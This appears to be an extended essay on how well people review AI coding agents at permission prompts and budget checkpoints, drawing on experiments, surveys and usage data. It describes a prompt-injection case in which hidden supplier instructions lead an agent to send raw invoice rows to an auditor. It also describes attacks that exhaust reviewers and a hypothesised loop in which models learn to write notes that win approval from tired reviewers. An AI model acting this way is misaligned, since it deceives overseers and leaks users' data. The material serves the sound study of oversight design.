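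The fault rate may not be constant either. Young noted that computer failures often come in clusters, because operators wrongly believe they have repaired the cause. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found a similar pattern in coding agents. They fitted statistical models to session logs and tested them on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors. A model in which each error temporarily raises the chance of more errors predicted the sessions better than one that ignored earlier errors. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the number of errors is small.

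They then simulated a project in which a supervisor can take control from an agent and hand it back. A policy that responded to recent errors did better than leaving the agent alone or keeping a person in charge throughout. When errors were more likely to cause further errors, the best policy they found kept a person in charge for longer. The equivalent at a budget checkpoint would be to approve a smaller budget after finding a fault and a larger one after several clean reviews. However, the simulated supervisor learns of errors as they happen, while a person at a budget checkpoint learns of them only at the pause, if at all.

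### Choosing a budget in practice

A developer can turn an interval into a budget by multiplying it by the agent's usual rate of spending. An agent that costs $4 an hour would need a budget of about $11.50 to pause every 2.9 hours. This works only if risk rises steadily with spending, because a fixed dollar budget doesn't adjust for riskier phases of a task. If one phase, such as emailing customers after a long stretch of reading, is 100 times as risky per hour as the rest, the interval during that phase should be a tenth as long, or about 17 minutes.

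*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting human decision points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. The formula supports relaxing them, but if the fault rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the interval between reviews should only double. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists accumulating cost as a reason to call in a person, along with unusual behaviour and actions the developer has marked for review in advance. Spending is more useful as one of several signals than as the only one.

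To set a token budget, Anthropic advises developers to run a representative sample of tasks without one, record how many tokens each task uses, and start with the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in 100 exceeds. They can then test higher and lower values. Anthropic does not mention the chance of a harmful mistake, the damage it could do or the quality of any review. That makes sense because the advice is for advisory budgets, which never trigger human review.

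The same method would work poorly for setting a budget checkpoint meant for safety. Out of 1,000 runs, about 10 would pause for review, and the other 990 would finish without one, whatever the agent had done. The 10 would include most of the runaway loops, so the method suits cost control. But if a developer gives the agent longer tasks and repeats the measurement, the budget will grow and reviews will become less frequent, even if the agent makes harmful mistakes as often as before.

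## How well people review repeated approval requests

There is little direct evidence of how many faults people catch at budget checkpoints. Nearly all the measurements come from permission prompts, although two studies of people checking finished code are more comparable to budget checkpoints.

### An experiment with planted commands

The catch rates in the worked example on review intervals come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The August article announced that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, would by default stop asking most subscribers to approve each action. A second model, the automated reviewer, would allow or block actions instead. The experiment compared this reviewer with people.

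A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about their approvals.

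Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
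| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943, so adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the reviewer's. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise, which makes a person less useful as a backup than people's overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

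With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting adds more uncertainty, and the true rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower. The testers had nothing to lose if the command ran, whereas developers working on their own company's database have more reason to be careful and know better what belongs there. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look reasonable.

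The testers' background also matters, since someone who rarely uses a command line may not recognise a destructive command. The article calls them "paid professional testers", but a chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them "paid developers". Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

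Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells agents for long tasks. The same article advertises that the automated reviewer makes it more practical to leave these agents running for hours. The company had been more cautious in March 2026, when its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called switching to the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured ordinary testers, most of whom evidently did not review carefully.

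### How much of this is fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people rather than the same people over time.

Anthropic does not say that it chose the planted prompt's position at random. Even with random placement, only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could appear in the late group, and people who click "approve" without reading get through more prompts. Some of the decline may therefore reflect which testers got that far, so the review-interval table based on these two rates may exaggerate how quickly attention wears out.

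Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so even with perfectly spaced prompts, people might catch no more than about 17%. Perhaps the testers were used to clicking "OK" in other software, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened in a test environment.

Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of all permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one.

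### An experiment in which people did better

People caught far more in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had no institutional or employer funding and registered the analysis plan before collecting data. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant took 11 actions that the user's instructions required and 7 that they did not cover.

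In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the instructions and let 94.1% of the required ones proceed. They did worst when an unrequested action looked helpful. All but four let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the better result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. They answered only 18 prompts. Before that, they judged eight examples of the kinds of action involved, which may have started them thinking about permissions. The actions were also of a different kind, such as buying a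 $25 lounge pass rather than running a dangerous command. The experiment shows that people can review prompts fairly well under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show which condition matters most.

Asking participants for approval less often did not obviously help. In a second group, a model handled 8 of the required actions, so participants answered 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, a slightly smaller share than the first group blocked. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to cause fatigue.

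A third group set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant then asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it two times out of three. Even so, participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

### What a 97% approval rate means

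Outside experiments, the figure companies usually publish is the share of prompts that users approve. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Code in March 2026 and 97% in August. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, based on one week of command-line sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, so for every 1,000 tool calls, users answered 158 prompts and refused about five.

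Many users may well approve by reflex, and Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that they do, but the rate can't establish it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looks approves 100%. The difference is too small to notice, and refusals for reasons other than danger would hide it. For example, a developer may refuse a safe command because the agent is looking in the wrong folder or wasting money.

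The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Dangerous requests seem to be rare. When Amazon's employees tried an automated reviewer in Kiro, it blocked fewer than 1% of the actions it examined.

Researchers faced the same ambiguity with web browsers. In 2013, users of Google's Chrome clicked through 70.2% of the warnings that a site's encryption could not be trusted. The researchers, quoted by WeLiveSecurity (2013), said that either people were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was showing them invalid ones. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which warnings were valid, which a count of clicks doesn't show. Planted commands avoid this problem because the people running the test already know whether each one should be approved.

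As further evidence of reflexive approval, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, so users would reject plans more often than single commands even if they read both with equal care.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how bad the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

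Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag manual and automated sessions equally often. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The two methods would be equally safe, and the automated rate would be lower only because more harmless sessions were flagged. Automated sessions could be flagged more often if, for example, an attempt that the automated reviewer blocks also tends to trigger a flag.

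The numbers in that example are invented, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. Sessions with an automated reviewer tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm, so a per-session comparison may understate the reviewer's advantage. Users also chose their own settings and may have chosen different ones for different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence about the quality of human review.

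### Why people stop looking

Psychologists and security researchers had described most of these failures long before coding agents existed. One is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used brain scans to study the effect and reported that both neural and behavioural responses weakened as warnings were repeated. So habituation is at least partly automatic, and telling people to concentrate is unlikely to prevent it.

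Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks and found that they obeyed permission warnings substantially less over time. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, obedience fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. Such warnings appear rarely and usually indicate a real danger, unlike an agent's frequent permission prompts.

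Doctors receive warnings that are more like permission prompts. Hospital software alerts them when a prescription might interact badly with another drug or with an allergy, and many of the alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. As with approval rates for agents, the override rate alone does not show how many of the decisions were wrong.

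Budget checkpoints are rarer, so people should habituate to them less, but they will eventually get used to a pause that always shows the same sentence and "Continue" button. A pause that shows what the agent has changed since the previous one would look different each time.

People also tend to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. People give up the search sooner after seeing many pictures without a tool.

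Budget checkpoints have an advantage over per-action prompts because reviewers would find something wrong often enough to keep looking. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. If a person has to approve each action separately, 0.1% of prompts will be for a harmful action. If each checkpoint covers 200 actions, about 18% of checkpoints will include at least one harmful action (1 − 0.999^200). However, each harmful action would be hidden among about 199 others.

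Skipping the review can be sensible. A developer who spends 10 seconds on each of 1,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command spends nearly three hours on it. That time is wasted if the command would have caused half an hour of repair work, but worthwhile if it would have destroyed the only copy of a customer database. Reviewing after every 200 actions, at five minutes a review, would take only 25 minutes in total, but it would come too late to save the database.

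### Trust in a reliable agent

Another cause is complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) links the problem to research on industrial and other automation that began decades ago. People who only monitor a machine also lose the practice they would need to take over from it. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for the paper described checking the system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

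They then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and many of those who missed them were highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

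This is worrying for budget checkpoints because the reviewer judges finished work and may have only the agent's own tests as evidence. It also means that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the review.

Complacency may also have contributed to the rise in approvals that *Habituation at the Gate* found in code review. In the study, 400 people completed 11,429 reviews of agents' proposed changes over seven months. They approved 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second.

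These reviewers had not simply become more lenient, since approval of code written by people fell in the same software projects over roughly the same period. Smaller proposals might have been easier to approve, but the agents' proposals did not get smaller. The companies behind the agents updated them during those months, so the code may have improved, but the study did not measure this directly.

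Even in their latest tenth of reviews, these people approved only 42.4% of the time, compared with 97% for permission prompts. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because many of the reviews that weren't approvals were comments without a verdict, but they suggest that people reviewing a substantial piece of work are less likely to approve automatically. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a developer who wants an agent to resume work.

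### Prompts that can't be judged

An attentive person may still approve a harmful command because the prompt doesn't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The person would have to read it to judge the request.

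This may partly explain why testers approved 83% of dangerous commands early in Anthropic's experiment, and why the result was better in Yan's, where the prompts spelled out the consequences. If so, making prompts clearer could help more than making them less frequent. The same reports also don't show how often people read a prompt, understood it and prevented the damage, because there is little to report in such cases.

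### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people, mostly in Sweden, Brazil and China, between June and August 2026, and used the answers to design a survey. They recruited survey respondents through professional contacts and sites such as LinkedIn and Reddit. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

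Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking similar and "I stopped caring". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

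People also said they check some requests more carefully than others, with 76.6% doing so when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. If they do, an average catch rate understates how well they handle the most alarming requests. However, most testers approved Anthropic's planted commands, even though the commands were clearly dangerous.

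These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of respondents had actually become less careful. People can also read a bad command carefully and still not recognise it, so the gap between the 47.7% who say they read and the 13.6% who caught the danger doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

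A second survey asked developers about seven kinds of action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 203 responses after discarding 380 others, mostly because respondents had rushed through the questions. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

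Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance. Someone who is lax about approval prompts may therefore still review finished code well, which is another reason not to apply the 13.6% catch rate directly to budget checkpoints.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, but developers who know more may be more willing to admit what they do, or they may hand agents more work in ways the survey didn't measure.

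In the survey, 63% of developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money wanted it to check in when it exceeded the expected time or tokens, compared with 20% of the other developers. People seem to want budget pauses mainly after they have had a run use too much time or money. The survey did not ask what they would examine during the pause.

### Keeping reviewers alert

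*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving people between tasks so that nobody reviews the same agent for too long. It also advises against choosing reviewers who benefit from approving the output, and against productivity targets that punish careful review. The advice about choosing reviewers is hard to follow at budget checkpoints, because the developer who renews the budget is usually the one waiting for the agent to finish.

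An organisation can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes occasionally showing them a harmless-looking request that contains a serious error, with software that blocks the action even if they approve it. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person. Repeated tests would show whether a reviewer's catch rate is falling. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which should encourage them to keep looking.

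The method would also work at a budget checkpoint. Before a pause, an operator could insert a faulty change into a copy of the agent's work and see whether the reviewer finds it before renewing the budget. Repeating this test would give the catch rate used in the formula for review intervals, and a team that pauses its agents several times a day could have a rough estimate within a few weeks.

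## What a reviewer can judge when the budget runs out

The catch rates measured on permission prompts may not carry over to budget checkpoints. No published experiment appears to have measured how many faults people find when an agent pauses at a limit on steps, time or money. The nearest evidence comes from AI models deciding whether to renew budgets, people checking short tasks at scheduled pauses, and people returning to finished work.

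### Experiments on scheduled pauses

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested a budget checkpoint directly, but with AI models as the approvers. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, repaired software with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. When the tokens ran out, the same model had to decide whether to extend the budget. It chose to continue 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the instructions presented both options neutrally.

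Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a separate controller model, which received the task, the number of tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands the agent had run. The test set contained 100 paused runs, half of which would succeed with more budget. Approving a run earned one point if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, while refusing always earned half a point, so the controller should have approved only runs with a better than even chance of success.

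Six models made the right choice 49% to 67% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Ramp Labs' table implies that four of them approved only 53% to 59% of the runs, although Ramp Labs writes that they approved in almost every case. When the models were given each task's chance of success, all six decided correctly every time, so their main problem was evidently telling promising runs from hopeless ones.

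Ramp sells spending controls, so the finding that agents need outside control suits its business. Newer models, or people who know the project, might also judge better than these controllers did. The controllers had to predict only whether a run would succeed, not whether the agent had done any harm.

In the closest experiment with people, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and cooked in a video game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. In some trials, participants checked the work only at the end. In others, the agent also paused for checks along the way, at points calculated from its error rate and the time that checks and repairs take.

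The pauses cut the average time to a correct result from 265 to 229 seconds. Each check took 38% less time because participants had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the version with pauses. Pauses saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This is a reason to make an agent's first budget smaller than the later ones, especially if the instructions might be ambiguous.

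These pauses resemble a step budget, but the tasks took about four minutes, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Someone renewing a budget after an agent has worked mostly well overnight has much less reason to expect an error. The experiment also measured time, so it doesn't show what share of errors people would miss.

Some much longer runs have paused at limits without any human checking the work for mistakes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five research runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft. The agents repeatedly hit usage limits, and each time a second agent sent a fixed message telling them to resume. In one run, the pauses totaled 6.3 hours.

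### How the decision differs from a permission prompt

Budget checkpoints are rarer than permission prompts, which should help people stay attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models an attack that wears reviewers out with a stream of requests. This attack is harder with budget checkpoints because an agent can't reach a second one until someone has renewed the budget after the first, whereas it can trigger a permission prompt whenever it attempts a restricted action.

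The other differences make the reviewer's job harder. A permission prompt shows the reviewer which action to judge, but at a budget checkpoint the reviewer first has to work out what to ask about.

Some of the harm may also have happened by the time the budget runs out, and refusing more money doesn't restore a deleted file. A reviewer who finds a bad change may want to undo it and then let the agent carry on. That takes two decisions, one about the past work and one about the next allowance, but a single "Continue" button combines them.

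Refusing is also more disruptive than at a permission prompt. An agent that can't run one command can often find another way to do the task, but an agent that has run out of budget stops, perhaps with the work half done. Stopping can then seem to waste the money already spent, which makes reviewers more likely to continue. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. Suppose a run has cost $20, and another $5 would give it a 30% chance of producing a fix worth $10. The expected value of spending that $5 is only $3, so the renewal is a bad deal however much the run has already cost. A reviewer who counts the $20 as a reason to continue will find it even harder to stop at $25.

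However, letting a run continue is sometimes the right decision. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 agent runs ended because they used up a budget of 5 million tokens. When the researchers let such runs continue past the limit, some agents produced substantially better results.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. If they reject more plans because they pay closer attention to them, that would be encouraging for budget checkpoints, which, like plans, are infrequent and cover a lot of work.

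But the number of choices in a plan could account for the whole gap. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one choice in a plan, and the objections are independent. A plan with 16 choices would then draw at least one objection about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16), so the user could reject 39% of such plans while reading them no more carefully than commands. Anthropic's figures can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test them by planting a known flaw in some plans and counting how many people find it.

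Even if users do read plans closely, they read them before the agent has done any work, when changing the plan takes a minute or two of typing. Raising the same objection after three hours of work may mean throwing that work away, so people would probably refuse to renew a budget less often than they reject a plan.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks for approval before it starts a series of chemical measurements. The software shows a card with the samples the agent may use, its objective, its method and its budget of injections into the instrument. A person approves the card once, and the software then checks each submission against those limits without asking again. A budget checkpoint could similarly show a plan for the next allowance, so that the reviewer has something specific to reject before the agent spends more.

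### Checking work that the agent has already done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

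In the second study, participants came back to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder. Still, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process.

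The third study added links from each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Participants who found an error did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%, though with only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest change. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 without it. This is a warning that showing a list of green ticks at a budget checkpoint might speed up approvals without improving them.

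These studies are closer to budget checkpoints than the experiments on permission prompts are, because participants judged a whole run. But the participants had an easier job than a reviewer at a budget checkpoint, who may have no answer to check, as in Avilla's paused run.

A budget can also run out partway through an edit. In *Rasoi* (2026), a study of a tool that displays structural changes to code, the 12 participants mostly used the tool after an agent had finished a large edit, or when the code no longer matched what they thought had happened. A dollar limit isn't tied to these moments, so it may stop the agent after it has renamed a function in 6 of 11 files, when the program doesn't run and the changes make little sense. An advisory budget slightly below the enforced one could give the model a chance to finish the edit and write a summary before it is stopped.

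### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer needs to know what changed since the last pause. For code this is fairly easy, because programmers' tools can show every added and deleted line. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious design, an experimental file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until a person has reviewed them. Damage to files is therefore not final until the review, even if the agent has been working for hours.

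A list of changed files doesn't cover what the agent did elsewhere, such as sending data to a website, and a log of commands can be as uninformative as a permission prompt. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what happens. It then condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted network connections and any passwords or keys the command read. In one case, the full record was 165 kilobytes and the report was 3.4 kilobytes. A script meant to check software dependencies had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers.

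When Wu and colleagues hid harmful code inside the programs that an agent ran, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Evidence about effects can therefore reveal harm that isn't apparent from the command text. However, the approver was a model that judged one command at a time, so these figures don't measure how well a person would use the reports. For a budget checkpoint, software could combine the reports from the whole run and list effects outside the workspace first, because a person usually can't reverse those by restoring files.

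The reviewer also needs an estimate of how much work remains and how much budget it will take. The agent is a poor source for this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed five models the records of their own runs on four kinds of task and asked at each step how much more budget the task would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it.

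The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, their predictions that the task was still feasible stayed above 70% even after 60% of the budget was gone, and they warned of failure only in the last 20%. Even so, stopping a run once the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A reviewer should therefore take a model's claim that it can't finish more seriously than its claim that it's nearly done, at least with models like these, which are older than today's best.

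An agent can also be wrong about having finished. *Agent in a Bottle* describes one that read the first 49 items of a dataset and concluded that there were no more, though there were millions. It submitted 49 answers and marked the task complete with almost 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unspent. A budget checkpoint can't catch this kind of mistake, because the agent never reaches the limit.

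A reviewer can judge the remaining work better from a record of what the agent has tried than from the agent's forecast. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye et al. (2026) designed a display that lists which approaches worked and which failed next to the tasks still open. *Omo* (2026) notes that a returning user must remember the original request, see how much of it the agent has completed and choose the next instruction. It proposes an experiment to test whether giving each project a place in a virtual room helps people do this, but nobody has run it yet.

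### When an allowed action completes a forbidden sequence

A departure from the task is hardest for a reviewer to see when no single action reveals it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

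The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because of where its contents came from, and the agent got those contents several steps earlier. A reviewer who sees only the final request can't tell that it breaks the rule.

The proposed solution is software that records which files the agent used to make each new file. Before an important action, it shows the reviewer the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement of the combined effect. In this case, the statement would be that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive them. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement but still has to decide whether the effect breaks the instruction.

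In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a test of this display with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The chronological log and the consequence display contained the same facts, arranged differently.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
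|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

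Harmful requests were also far more common than they would be in ordinary work, which probably made the volunteers more careful.

The display depends on the software that tracks the files, which flagged 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the software found 69, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of past events. A reviewer would get no warning about the violations it missed, and a clear statement about everything else might make the reviewer too trusting.

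The volunteers were answering permission prompts, so they could still stop the file from going out. At a budget checkpoint, the auditor might already have had the file for two hours. The software could still use the same records to list everything that had left the workspace and what it came from. The reviewer could then contact the auditor and correct the instructions before renewing the budget.

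### How using agents may weaken reviewers

Better displays won't help much if reviewers lose the ability to judge what they see. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that using agents causes this loss. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it and follow the details less closely. When they have to check the result, they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent followed its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

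Tired reviewers approve more quickly, and this could affect the next generation of agents. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains models on them, the models will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Reviewers examine these even less closely, so their approvals become a worse training signal.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi trace the first half of this argument to a 1983 paper on automation by Lisanne Bainbridge. The complete loop is still a hypothesis, and they describe the loop as potential. Some of the research they cite is not closely related to agent review, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. The last step of the loop happens only if developers train on approvals without checking whether people should have given them.

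The equivalent at a budget checkpoint would be a model that learns to write progress notes that get its budget renewed. An experiment by Ramp Labs suggests that a persuasive note could matter a lot. When Ramp Labs added a sentence of advice from a supposed colleague, one controller, GPT-5.4 Mini, was 98% accurate if the advice was good and 6% accurate if it was bad. People may be less easily swayed, but nobody has run the same test on them.

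Data from Claude Code give some reason to think that experienced users keep supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

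Experienced users also let the agent do more without asking, and they may interrupt more because each turn then gives them more to object to. A count of interruptions also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. The data show that many experienced users still watch the agent while they are at the computer, but that is little help when a run reaches its limit while they are away.

### Remedies and their costs

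Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect remedies from research on automation and add a few of their own, but they don't test any of them. Other researchers have tried some of the remedies on agents, mostly in short simulated tasks.

**Deliberate friction** makes the reviewer think before approving. For example, the software could ask reviewers to record their own view before it reveals the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The closest tests on agents are Zhou and colleagues' scheduled pauses and Hossain and colleagues' consequence display, but neither made people write anything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest such exercises as future work to counter the false confidence they found.

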